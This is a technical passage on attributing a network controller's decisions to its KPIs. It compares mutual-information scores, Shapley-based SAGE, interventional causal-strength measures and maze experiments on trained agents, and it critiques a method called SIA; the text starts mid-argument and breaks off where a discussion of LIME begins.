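To compute the conditional mutual information between KPI j and the action given KPI k, an engineer sorts the decisions into groups by the symbol of KPI k, calculates the mutual information between KPI j and the action within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its size. In the example, the agent always picks the same bitrate within a bandwidth group, so throughput has no uncertainty left to reduce and its conditional mutual information given bandwidth is 0. Bandwidth's conditional mutual information given throughput is 0.469 bits, because bandwidth removes all the uncertainty that throughput leaves.

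A conditional mutual information of zero does not prove that the policy ignores a KPI. If throughput always matched bandwidth, neither would add information about the action once the other was known, and only an experiment on the inputs could show which one the policy uses.

A positive conditional mutual information does not prove that the policy uses the KPI, because the engineer conditions on a symbol while the policy reads the raw number. Suppose an agent ignores throughput and switches bitrate at the median bandwidth, which lies in the middle of SIA's Medium band. That band holds a fifth of all decisions, and within it the bandwidth symbol does not show which bitrate the agent will pick. If throughput indicates the correct side of the median 70% of the time there, it adds 0.119 bits for those decisions, or 0.024 bits averaged over all decisions.

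### KPIs that matter only in combination

Suppose an agent raises its bitrate when exactly one of two KPIs is favourable and holds it otherwise. The KPIs are independent, and each is favourable half the time.

| | Second KPI unfavourable | Second KPI favourable |
|---|---|---|
| First KPI unfavourable | hold | raise |
| First KPI favourable | raise | hold |

Learning that the first KPI is favourable leaves the chance of a raise unchanged at 50%. Each KPI alone therefore has 0 bits of mutual information with the action, but the two together determine the action and provide 1 bit. Once an observer knows one KPI, learning the other provides the full bit.

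Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, use a noisy copy to show that a variable can be informative alone but not alongside others, and an exactly-one rule to show the reverse. In their example, a doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether measuring one more biomarker would improve a prediction based on all the rest. They point out that no one score can answer both questions. Similarly, an engineer needs the single-KPI scores to find which KPIs are associated with the agent's actions, and the conditional scores to find which KPIs an observer could do without.

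The individual scores are exactly zero only because each KPI is favourable half the time. If each were favourable 70% of the time, each would score 0.10 bits and the pair would score 0.98 bits. With a long log, an engineer would notice both KPIs but rank them far too low. A milder and more plausible rule is to raise the bitrate only when both KPIs are favourable. If each is favourable half the time, each then scores 0.311 bits and the pair scores 0.811 bits.

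SIA's symbols capture some of these interactions, because each symbol combines the level and forecast trend of one KPI. For example, an agent might raise its bitrate when throughput is either high or about to rise, but not both. If levels and trends were independent and evenly split, each would score 0 on its own, while the symbol combining them would score 1 bit. If the agent instead raised its bitrate when either throughput or buffer was high, but not both, each KPI would score 0, because SIA never combines symbols from different KPIs.

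Jabbari and colleagues write that keeping a separate record for each KPI "leverages KPI independence". This is hard to reconcile with their diagnosis of the forecast-fed agent, where they treat bandwidth and throughput as correlated inputs. Separate records can also be insufficient when KPIs are independent, as they are in the exactly-one example.

### The chain rule

The *chain rule* connects single scores with the information that two KPIs carry jointly:

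I(S₁, S₂; A) = I(S₁; A) + I(S₂; A | S₁).

The first KPI lowers the uncertainty about the action from H(A) to H(A|S₁), the second lowers it further to H(A|S₁, S₂), and the two reductions add up to the total drop. With more KPIs, each new reduction is conditional on all the KPIs already counted. The order of counting changes the individual reductions but not their total. For the copied KPI, counting bandwidth first gives 1 + 0 bits, and counting throughput first gives 0.531 + 0.469 bits.

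Single scores don't condition on the other KPIs, so their sum can be higher or lower than the joint information. The joint information is 1 bit for both the copied KPI and the exactly-one rule, but the sum is 1.531 bits for the copied KPI, which is more than the entropy of the action, and 0 for the exactly-one rule. The sum of two single scores minus their joint information is the *co-information*, which also equals I(S₁; S₂) − I(S₁; S₂ | A). For independent KPIs the first term is zero, so the co-information cannot be positive, and the two single scores can understate the total but not overstate it.

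Even when the KPIs' individual scores add up to their joint information, the sum can hide both redundancy and information available only from the KPIs together. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) includes a case that translates into an agent with four actions. Two KPIs both show whether the network is busy, and each also carries its own yes-or-no signal. The agent's action depends on whether the network is busy and on whether exactly one of the two signals is "yes". Each KPI scores 1 bit and the pair carries 2 bits, so the scores add up. But both KPIs score for the same bit, which is whether the network is busy. Finding out whether exactly one signal is "yes" requires both KPIs.

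The separate tables for each KPI do not determine the joint information. Suppose two KPIs each indicate the agent's action with 90% accuracy. SIA's records would be the same whether the two always err together or err independently, but Van Santen and colleagues calculate that the pair carries 0.531 bits in the first case, no more than either KPI alone, and 0.742 bits in the second.

The chain rule also applies within a single symbol, where it could help show whether an agent uses its forecasts. The information in a full throughput symbol equals the information in its direction and level, plus the information that the forecast trend adds to them. SIA reports only the total, but an engineer could calculate the trend's contribution from the same 270-cell table. After 1,000 decisions, the contribution expected by chance would be about 0.11 bits. A value well above that would show that the trend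 helps predict the action beyond what direction and level predict, though the agent might still be reacting to the older readings behind the forecast.

### Dividing the information into parts

Co-information gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, tries to measure the two separately. It divides the joint information of two KPIs into a redundant part that either KPI provides, a part unique to each, and a synergistic part that appears only when an observer reads both. The parts must satisfy three equations:

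I(S₁; A) = redundant + unique₁

I(S₂; A) = redundant + unique₂

I(S₁, S₂; A) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns in general, but in the two examples above, requiring that no part be negative determines the answer. Throughput's 0.531 bits are entirely redundant, and bandwidth has another 0.469 bits of its own. In the exactly-one example, the whole bit is synergistic.

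The rule that requires both KPIs to be favourable has no such forced answer. Van Santen and colleagues compare several measures on it, with these results in bits:

| Measure | Redundant | Unique to each KPI | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| I-dep | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| BROJA and MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

Hi-Fi assigns the least redundancy that keeps every part of the decomposition non-negative. MMI (minimum mutual information) assigns the most, setting redundancy equal to the smaller of the two KPIs' individual mutual information scores with the action. BROJA, named after its five inventors, uses the most redundant joint distribution that preserves each KPI's joint distribution with the action. I-dep assigns an amount between those of Hi-Fi and MMI.

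The KPIs are independent, which suggests that they have no information in common. But an observer can infer the same thing from an unfavourable reading of either KPI, that the agent will hold its bitrate. Van Santen and colleagues note that the three mutual information values are not enough to determine whether the 0.311 bits from one KPI have the same content as the 0.311 bits from the other.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one, partly because some attractive requirements contradict each other. One such requirement would extend the chain rule to redundancy about a composite action. For example, the agent that divides radio capacity among types of traffic chooses both resource shares and scheduling rules. An engineer can compute a KPI's mutual information with the shares, then with the rules given the shares, and add the two to get its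 mutual information with the whole action. Liardi and colleagues prove that redundancy cannot be added this way if it also meets the basic requirements of the original framework. An engineer who analyses the shares first can therefore get a different result from one who starts with the rules.

The number of parts also grows from 4 for two KPIs to 18 for three, 166 for four and more than 7.8 million for six.

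The choice of measure can also change the qualitative conclusion. In random distributions generated by Van Santen and colleagues, BROJA gave both redundancy and synergy in at least 91% of cases, whereas Hi-Fi never gives both for the same pair. A finding that two KPIs are partly redundant and partly synergistic may therefore be weak evidence about the agent. Lower bounds that hold for every non-negative decomposition are safer to report. The unique information of the higher-scoring KPI in a pair is at least the difference between the two scores, and the synergy is at least the joint information minus the sum of the scores.

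### Sharing the credit with SAGE

An engineer who wants one number per KPI can divide the joint information according to a fixed rule, which avoids having to define redundancy. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) does this with Shapley additive global importance (SAGE). SAGE uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. The players join one at a time, and each receives the extra profit it adds. A player's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it receives over all possible orders of joining.

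In SAGE the players are inputs and the profit is a reduction in prediction error. Under *log loss*, the error of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The best possible predictor of an action has an average error of H(A) if it knows no KPIs and H(A|S₁) if it knows the first, so the reduction is exactly the mutual information. For an ideal predictor and two KPIs, the SAGE value of the first is

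½ I(S₁; A) + ½ I(S₁; A | S₂).

With K KPIs, the formula averages the conditional mutual information between a KPI and the action, given each set of the other KPIs. It first averages over sets of the same size, then gives each size, from zero to K − 1, equal weight. The values are never negative and add up to the joint information. The table gives these values in bits for the constructed agents.

| Agent and KPI | Alone | Given the other KPI | SAGE value |
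|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput copies bandwidth: bandwidth | 1 | 0.469 | 0.734 |
| Throughput copies bandwidth: throughput | 0.531 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Raise if exactly one is favourable: each KPI | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raise if both are favourable: each KPI | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.406 |

The requirement of an ideal predictor is hard to meet in most machine learning but easy to meet here, because the policy's output is by definition the true probability of each action in a given state. Predicting from only some of the KPIs is harder, because an engineer would have to average the policy's output over situations that share the known values, and a log may contain few such situations. Covert and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the missing inputs from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones. They acknowledge that the result then reflects the information in an input less and the model's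 mechanism more.

SAGE detects the two KPIs in the exactly-one example, which single scores miss completely. However, it also gives throughput 0.266 bits in the first example, although the agent ignores throughput. This is the main objection to SAGE in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025). They simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended only on the first, and SAGE gave the second a clearly positive value. In their view, an input should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what all the other inputs provide. Under log loss, the conditional mutual information given all other inputs meets this condition, but SAGE does not.

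*MinShap* (2026) gives an example of a chain of three variables, in which each is the previous one plus noise and the outcome is the third plus noise. If importance is measured by explained variance, the Shapley value, which averages over all six orders of adding the variables, is 0.33 for the first, 0.83 for the second and 1.83 for the third. The first two together get more than a third of the credit, although they add no information about the outcome once the third is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise warns against using a global Shapley score as a rule for choosing which inputs to keep.

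Crediting an unused input can be useful or misleading, depending on the question. Covert and colleagues acknowledged that unused inputs can receive credit and thought it desirable in some cases. An operator whose bandwidth sensor has failed would want to know that throughput predicts the agent's behaviour almost as well as bandwidth does. The credit would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the policy uses, but SIA's single score has the same weakness and gives throughput twice as much credit.

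Drawing the missing inputs from their overall distribution removes the credit for unused inputs, but it may feed the model combinations that never occur. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, regards the choice between this version and the one that accounts for links between inputs as unsettled, because the two suit different questions. Gnasso also supplies confidence intervals for the second version. In simulations with 500 observations and five inputs, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. These intervals apply to squared error and continuous inputs, so an engineer working with symbols and log loss would need a different method.

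### The cost of looking at KPIs together

With six actions, a joint table for two 45-symbol KPIs has 45 × 45 × 6, or 12,150 cells, compared with 270 for one KPI. The chance level rises with the number of cells. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026), a paper on fairness in classifiers, derives the leading error of the plug-in estimate of conditional mutual information. This error equals the one for two variables multiplied by the number of values of the conditioning variable, so conditioning on a 45-symbol KPI makes it 45 times larger.

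After 1,000 decisions the formula gives an error of 7.1 bits, which is impossible because the agent's action entropy is at most 2.585 bits. The log is far too short for the approximation to hold. Reducing the error to 0.01 bits would take about 714,000 decisions, or 33 days of continuous video in four-second chunks, compared with 18 hours for a single score. Xu assumes that every combination of symbols and actions can occur. Related KPIs such as bandwidth and throughput rarely take opposite extremes at the same time, so their error would be smaller.

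Coarser symbols reduce the error more than longer logs do. If the symbols record only the five levels of each KPI, the joint table has 150 cells and the error falls to 0.01 bits after about 7,200 decisions. But a coarser symbol for the known KPI also omits more information, which can raise the score of a copy that the agent doesn't use, as in the Medium band example. An engineer can check for this by varying only the number of levels of the known KPI. If throughput's conditional score shrinks towards its chance level as the bandwidth bands get narrower, the score probably came from the coarse bands.

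To test a conditional score for significance, an engineer can shuffle one KPI's symbols only among decisions that have the same symbol for the other KPI. This preserves the link between the two KPIs but breaks any link between the shuffled KPI and the action that the other KPI doesn't explain. The shuffle changes almost nothing in groups of one or two decisions, so the test is weak when many groups are that small. Like an ordinary shuffle, it also doesn't account for the dependence between successive decisions.

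Conditioning on all other KPIs at once usually requires too much data. For an agent with six KPIs at five levels each, the other five can take 3,125 combinations, and keeping the error to 0.01 bits would require about 4.5 million decisions, or seven months of video. *MCIR* (2026), which builds explanations from conditional mutual information, describes the same sparsity as the set of known variables grows. SAGE has the further problem that the number of subsets to consider grows quickly with the number of inputs. Six KPIs have 64 subsets, but SIA's redesigned video agent receives at least 39 separate numbers if each time step counts as an input, and 39 inputs have about 550 billion subsets. Implementations therefore have to approximate, as *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for such scores, notes.

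A step-by-step search needs less computation. At each step, the engineer adds the KPI that changes the score most and tests whether the change exceeds chance, stopping when no addition does. Applications of Hi-Fi use such a search. It would find the partner in the exactly-one example, because adding it raises the other KPI's score from 0 to 1 bit. It would fail if the action depended on whether an odd number of three KPIs was favourable, since no single addition would then change the score.

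### Single scores as a first screen

Despite these drawbacks, scores for individual KPIs are quick to compute. Each needs only one small table, so the work grows in proportion to the number of KPIs. Jabbari and colleagues report 0.61 milliseconds for a global explanation of the agent with the most inputs. With a log of a few thousand decisions, an engineer may be able to estimate only these individual scores.

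A reliably high score for one KPI also limits how much the others can add. The joint information is at least as large as the highest single score, so if one KPI scores 0.8 of a possible 1 bit, all the others together can add at most 0.2 bits. An engineer who finds such a KPI can often stop looking for a complicated explanation of the agent's behaviour, even without knowing whether the policy uses that KPI or a close copy of it.

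Using the ranking to discard KPIs is risky. High-ranked KPIs may be copies of one another, which an engineer can check with little extra work by computing conditional scores for the top few from their levels alone. KPIs that are informative only in combination are more likely to rank near the bottom. An agent with six KPIs has only 15 pairs, and an engineer with about 7,200 decisions can compute each pair's joint information about the action from the levels before dropping any KPI.

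## Tests that change the policy's inputs

All the scores so far, including those for pairs of KPIs, come from logs, which contain only the combinations of inputs that happened to occur. Such scores are not enough to support Jabbari and colleagues' claim that mutual information shows which metrics "most strongly steer decisions". A KPI steers a decision if changing the KPI would change the decision. An engineer can test this directly with an *intervention*, setting an input by hand and recording what the policy does. Jabbari and colleagues report no such test of their ranking.

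An engineer may want to know which KPIs predict the action, which inputs the policy uses, or what would change the action if someone altered it in the real system. The answers can differ. Suppose a policy uses throughput but ignores bandwidth. Bandwidth still predicts the action because throughput rises and falls with it. Changing only the bandwidth value in the policy's input would have no effect, but if an operator added capacity to the link, throughput would rise and the agent would choose a higher bitrate. Mutual information measures only how well a KPI predicts the action.

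### Shuffling one input

Suppose bandwidth and throughput are both Low half the time and both High the other half, and the agent picks the higher of two bitrates when they are High. Which KPI the network uses cannot be determined from any log, because one is never Low while the other is High.

An engineer who can run the network can create those situations by shuffling the logged bandwidth values, leaving the other inputs unchanged and running the network again. Half of the situations now contain the wrong bandwidth. If the network depends only on bandwidth, half of its actions change, while shuffling throughput changes none. The amount of change in the actions is the input's *permutation importance*. For a policy that chooses actions at random, comparing the action probabilities before and after the shuffle is better, because sampled actions would differ between two runs even without the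 shuffle.

Unlike mutual information, this test does not inflate the score of an unused input by chance. Shuffling an input the network does not use leaves the output probabilities exactly the same, however short the log. The engineer can test a KPI by moving its whole list of past readings together, or test a single time step by shuffling only that position in the list.

The second option would help explain why the forecast-fed video agent's throughput readings were most informative two steps back. The earlier agent that averages its last five readings produces the same peak. Shuffling any one of those five readings would change about 9% of its actions, and shuffling the reading from five steps back would change none. If Jabbari and colleagues' diagnosis is right, shuffling the video agent's reading from two steps back should change clearly more actions than shuffling either neighbouring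 reading.

### Measuring influence in bits

The share of actions that change is easy to understand but hard to compare with mutual information. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) propose a measure in bits based on the same kind of shuffle. They reject mutual information as a general measure of causal strength because a common cause can make two variables dependent when neither influences the other. They also reject conditional mutual information because it can miss a real influence. A variable that copies another adds no information once the other is known, even if it alone produces the effect.

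Their alternative treats each influence as a wire that someone can cut. The loose end then receives random values with the same overall distribution as before. The causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the one after the cut. For a policy, let x be the reading of KPI k and z all the other inputs. The strength is

Cₖ = Σ p(x, z) D( π(·|x, z) ‖ Σ p(x′) π(·|x′, z) ),

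where the outer sum runs over the situations in the log and the inner sum over replacement readings x′. To compute it, an engineer runs the network on a logged situation, then runs it again with, say, 100 readings of the KPI from other situations and averages the resulting action probabilities. The divergence of the first distribution from this average, itself averaged over the log, gives Cₖ. A log of 1,000 decisions needs about 100,000 runs of the network for each KPI.

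Janzing and colleagues prove that the causal strength equals the conditional mutual information given the other inputs, plus a nonnegative term that is zero if the KPI is independent of those inputs. In the earlier example where throughput matched bandwidth 90% of the time and the agent used only bandwidth, bandwidth has a conditional score of 0.469 bits and a causal strength of 1 bit. A conditional score above zero therefore shows that the network uses a KPI, provided the engineer conditions on the full values of all the other inputs. Conditioning on symbols is not enough, as the earlier example of the wide Medium band showed.

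When an engineer tests several inputs at once, the result depends on how they are shuffled. Suppose the two KPIs in the earlier exactly-one example are always equal, so the agent never raises its bitrate. Shuffling both columns in the same random order keeps them equal, so no action changes, as if the network read neither KPI. Shuffling either column alone changes half of the actions. Janzing and colleagues therefore give each cut wire its own independent random values, which guarantees that a group of inputs has nonzero strength if any of its members has an effect.

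Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already replaced observation with intervention in the formula for mutual information. Their *information flow* is, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains it, the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter fixes the background variables and randomises the cause. To isolate a direct influence, the experimenter has to fix all other sources, or at least enough of them to block every indirect route, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out. This is hard in a brain or an economy but easy for a policy without memory, because its only sources are its inputs. Setting one of the network's inputs also leaves the others unchanged, so the flow becomes

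Fₖ = Σ p(z) Σ p(x) D( π(·|x, z) ‖ Σ p(x′) π(·|x′, z) ).

This differs from the causal strength only in drawing x and z separately instead of averaging over the pairs that occurred together.

Ay and Polani show what their measure adds by comparing two mechanisms that produce identical data. In a version of their comparison with the two equal KPIs, one agent reads only bandwidth. The other follows the KPIs when they agree and picks a bitrate at random when they disagree. The KPIs never disagree in the log, so both agents leave the same records.

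| | Bandwidth-only agent: bandwidth | Bandwidth-only agent: throughput | Cautious agent: each KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Causal strength (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Actions changed by shuffling | 50% | 0% | 25% |

No analysis of the log, however clever, could produce different scores for the two agents.

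The comparison has to be made within each situation. If the KPIs in the exactly-one example are independent, setting one by hand while the other varies leaves the chance of a raise at 50%, so the KPI seems to have no effect. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) study a measure that also lets the other inputs vary in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*. It is the entropy of the effect, here the agent's action, before an intervention minus the average entropy afterward, and they show that it can be negative. If the two KPIs are always equal, for example, the agent never raises its bitrate and its action entropy is zero. Setting one KPI by hand makes the action unpredictable, so the score is −1 bit. The score correctly describes a loss of predictability, but ranking KPIs by it would put an influential one last.

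The flows of separate KPIs also may not add up to their joint flow. When the two KPIs in the exactly-one example are independent, each has a flow of 1 bit, and their joint flow is also 1 bit. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) traces the lack of a chain rule to the interventions.

### Feedback from earlier actions

A controllable KPI can predict the agent's action because earlier actions shaped that KPI. SIA's video agent is penalized for changes in quality, which gives it a reason to repeat its last choice. Jabbari and colleagues attribute the high Influence Score of the last bitrate to this penalty.

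The persistent agent from earlier ignores its buffer. Suppose it has two bitrates and keeps its last one 90% of the time. If the low bitrate always leaves the buffer High and the high bitrate always leaves it Low, the buffer symbol identifies the last bitrate and has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the next one. Yet shuffling the buffer readings the agent receives would not change its bitrate choices.

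Some of this feedback can be separated out in a log. *Directed Information* (2026) splits the mutual information between two whole sequences as follows:

I(Sⁿ; Aⁿ) = I(Sⁿ → Aⁿ) + I(Aⁿ⁻¹ → Sⁿ).

Here Sⁿ is the sequence of n KPI symbols and Aⁿ is the sequence of actions. The forward part measures how much the symbols so far reduce uncertainty about each action once the earlier actions are known. The feedback part equals the average difference between observing the KPI sequence and setting it by hand. If the starting buffer is unrelated to the persistent agent's choices, the agent's buffer and bitrate sequences have about 47 bits of mutual information over a 100-chunk video, all of it from feedback.

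However, a forward part of zero does not prove that the agent ignores its buffer. An agent that read the buffer and ignored its last bitrate could leave the same log, because in this example each can be inferred from the other. Ay and Polani describe two processes that alternate between 0 and 1 in opposite phase. Each might copy the other's last state, or each might invert its own. Both mechanisms produce the same sequences, and a log-based measure that accounts for the past is zero for both, but the information flow is 1 bit if the processes copy each other and zero if each inverts its own state. Setting one process by hand shows which mechanism is at work.

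The same caution applies to SIA's local explanations. In one run of the multi-antenna scheduler, the agent reduced the resources for one group of users at step 9, and the amount of data sent to them fell. At step 11 the KPI for the amount of data sent reached VeryLow, its Influence Score rose to nearly 0.8, and the agent gave the group more resources again. Jabbari and colleagues call this a clear causal chain. That is plausible because the agent observes the KPI, but the agent could also have responded to another input that changed over the same steps. An engineer could check by running the network on the inputs from step 11 with the KPI set back to its value before the fall. If the agent still chose the same allocation, the low KPI would not have been the reason for that choice.

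### Rare situations

Mutual information can be low for an input that fully determines the action, as with the player who copied the majority. Suppose a controller switches a transmitter off whenever an alarm is on and leaves it running otherwise. The alarm has only 0.011 bits of mutual information with the action if it is on in 1 of 1,000 steps, but 1 bit if it is on half the time.

Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a lottery in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Winning greatly changes a person's spending, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero. They distinguish the effect of the lottery on spending in general from the effect of winning it, and define measures for specific values of a cause. An engineer can similarly use SIA's tables to list the divergence for each symbol separately. When the alarm is on, the divergence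 is log₂ 1,000, or almost 10 bits.

In *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016) call the influence that a cause has at its present frequency *factual* and the influence it could have *potential*. In a city with very few smokers, smoking may have little factual influence on lung cancer but great potential influence. The paper considers two measures of potential influence. *Uniform mutual information* keeps the responses to each value of the cause but makes all the values equally common. The capacity-based measure instead chooses the frequencies that maximize the mutual information, and this maximum is the *channel capacity* in Shannon's theory of communication.

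The two agree on the simple alarm but not if someone divides its "off" state into four symbols that all produce the same action.

| Alarm symbols | Observed frequencies (bits) | Uniform (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, off | 0.011 | 1 | 1 |
| On, four kinds of off | 0.011 | 0.722 | 1 |

The policy is the same, but the uniform value drops because "on" now has a weight of one fifth. Gao and colleagues prefer capacity partly because such relabelling does not affect it. For SIA, using capacity would also make KPIs with 15 and 45 symbols easier to compare.

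Neither version is easy to estimate from a log. Among 10,000 decisions, the alarm would be on in about ten, and the uniform version would give those ten half of the total weight. Janzing and colleagues prefer the observed frequencies for this reason, and because they want to measure how much the frequent changes in the cause influence the effect. Neither version removes misleading associations. Gao and colleagues assume that nothing else influences both variables. The buffer that the persistent agent ignores would still score 0.531 bits if its levels were equally common. An engineer with access to the network can avoid both problems by setting the alarm to on and off in the same logged situations and comparing the actions.

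### Experiments on small trained agents

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) showed in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that observing an agent can be badly misleading. They trained agents to move around small simulated grids, then altered the grids and recorded what the agents did. They estimated each probability from 1,000 runs.

In one experiment, a reward lay at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze, and the floor was either grass or sand. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor type matched the reward's side. Agent B had trained with every combination of floor and side. In mazes where floor and reward matched, both agents almost always found the reward. When the researchers moved the reward at random, agent B still went left in 99.6% of runs with the reward on the left, but agent A did so in only 53.6%. When they changed the floor instead, agent A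 went to the side that matched the floor about 99% of the time, and agent B did so about half the time.

A mutual information ranking from the original mazes would have missed the difference between the agents. When both sides are equally common, the reward's location in those mazes has 0.93 bits of mutual information with agent A's choice and 0.96 bits with agent B's. The floor has the same values because it always matches the reward's location. When the reward moves independently of the floor, the mutual information between its location and agent A's choice falls below 0.001 bits, while agent B's value stays at 0.96 bits.

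A second maze tested a form of feedback. The agents saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn left or right at the end, when the cue was out of sight. Agent a had an internal memory and agent b did not. Both turned the correct way in at least about 98% of runs, and both walked along the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed agent a to the opposite wall, it still turned the correct way 99.6% of the time. When they pushed agent b, it did so in 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other, because it had used its position as a memory. In a log, position would predict the final turn for both agents, although only agent b relied on it.

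A lack of association can also mislead. In a third world, a reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed and that a key could open. One agent usually left the key behind only when the door was already open, so it collected the reward 97.4% of the time with the key and 98.9% without it, as if the key made no difference. When the researchers assigned the key at random, the agent collected the reward 97.9% of the time with the key and 49.7% without it.

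Another test used situations that never occurred in the log. An agent trained with rewards only in the south of a room collected 96.5% of them, but only 23% after the researchers moved the rewards to the north. Reweighting the log would not have revealed this drop, because the log contained no rewards in the north.

The worlds were small enough for the researchers to guess which features mattered. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding good hypotheses takes a lot of work and that they did not calculate confidence intervals. For a network controller, the candidates are at least known, since an engineer can test every input in turn.

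### Changes that spread through the system

Moving a reward in a maze changes the world, while shuffling a column changes only the network's input. The difference matters when one KPI affects another. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wang, Meng and colleagues developed a measure for changes to the world. They start from a diagram of which variables affect which and use logged data to learn a function for each variable. To explain a decision, they increase or decrease one variable by a small amount δ, let the change spread to the variables that depend on it, and compute the new action. The variable's importance is the size of the change in the action divided by δ.

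One test of the method used a simulated car that had to cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. The state held the car's speed, distance from the start and distance to the end. The best policy depends only on the distance to the end. While the car was switching from acceleration to braking, both distances reached an importance of 0.502, and the importance of speed stayed at zero. A *saliency* method, which changes one input and holds the others fixed, would assign the distance from the start an importance of zero.

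Both results are correct. The policy does not use the distance from the start, but moving the car forward shortens the distance to the end, which makes the car brake. Wang and colleagues consider their result the more meaningful explanation. That is true for someone who can move the car, but the saliency result is the useful one for someone who wants to know which sensor's failure would affect the controller.

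In a simulated irrigation problem, one method gave humidity a higher score than saliency did, because humidity also affects crop weight, which the policy takes into account. The method also scored rainfall, which was not one of the policy's inputs. SIA could not score rainfall, because it scores only the KPIs that the agent observes.

Measuring changes in the action can miss an important variable. In a simplified game of Blackjack, the player's total is crucial to the choice between drawing another card and stopping, yet its measured importance was zero at most steps because changing it by one point rarely changed the choice. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the change in expected future reward, which gave more sensible results for the total. But they note that this measure can assign importance to a variable that affects the reward but not the choice, such as pests that damage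 a crop regardless of how much water it receives. If a policy has action probabilities, an engineer can compare those instead, since they can shift even when the preferred action stays the same.

The method depends on the diagram, and a wrong arrow would give wrong scores. For video streaming, the rule for the next buffer level gives one part of the diagram. It is less clear whether throughput depends on the chosen bitrate, as the earlier evidence from Pensieve and Puffer showed. Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing scores computed with different values of δ.

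### Impossible inputs and the case for observation

Interventions on the network can create impossible inputs. A chunk of 11.4 megabits takes 5.7 seconds to download at 2 Mbps. Shuffling the download times might give the network the same chunk size and throughput with a download time of one second. Training did not cover such inputs, so the network's response may be arbitrary. Shuffling forecasts similarly pairs a forecast with past readings that no forecaster would have based it on.

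*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* objects that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed one. Running a copy of a network on altered inputs does not disturb the live agent, but it is still unclear how well the result describes the agent's behaviour on its normal inputs. The cautious agent, for example, chooses randomly only when its two KPIs disagree. If they never disagree in deployment, a score that depends on those random choices describes behaviour that no viewer will experience.

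Researchers who explain predictions with Shapley values have had the same argument. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared a version that breaks the links between inputs with one that preserves them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four measurements of 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index. The version that breaks the links gave body mass index no credit, while the version that preserves them gave it some because it correlates with measurements the model used.

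They then tested both versions on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan, setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks the links. With the other version, some of the changes were to features that the model did not use. In a second task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group. This time, the version that preserves the links found more of the 40 genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data, and that most explanations of models should be true to the model.

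SIA's claim about steering concerns the model itself, so testing it requires an intervention. The argument from the gene experiment does not carry over to a policy, because the policy network itself produces the actions. The fitted model in the gene experiment was only a stand-in for the biology, and a different model might have selected different genes.

Observational scores are still the right choice for some questions about deployment. An operator might want to predict the agent's bitrates from a few KPIs without access to the network, or to know which measurements would reveal an unusual decision. Here, a KPI that duplicates another is as useful as the original, and the policy's response to impossible combinations of inputs is irrelevant. The top-scoring KPIs could accurately be described as those "most closely associated with decisions in this log".

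An engineer can create fewer impossible inputs by exchanging readings only between situations in which the other inputs are similar. If two KPIs are close copies of each other, however, the exchanged readings barely differ, and the test can no longer tell the KPIs apart. The engineer can instead change the bandwidth in a recording, let a simulator update the throughput, download times and buffer, and see which bitrates the agent picks. This keeps the inputs consistent with one another, but it measures the effect of bandwidth on the whole system and does not show which inputs the policy network reads.

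## Comparison with other ways of explaining a whole policy

An engineer can compute mutual information from a log alone, whereas an intervention requires the policy network or a simulator. Explanation methods also differ in the questions they answer. *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of explainable controllers for mobile networks by Guo, Zhong and colleagues, lists questions that operators cannot easily answer, such as which features drive the allocation of capacity, in what traffic the policy will take capacity from one service to give it to another, and how a sequence of actions prevents congestion later. A ranking of KPIs helps only with the first of these.

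### Whether two methods agree on a streaming agent

A ranking is more credible if an unrelated method produces the same one. In *Cracking Open the Black Box*, Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019) studied the original Pensieve agent with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME varies the inputs around one decision and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. An input's weight in that model shows how sensitive the decision is to that input.

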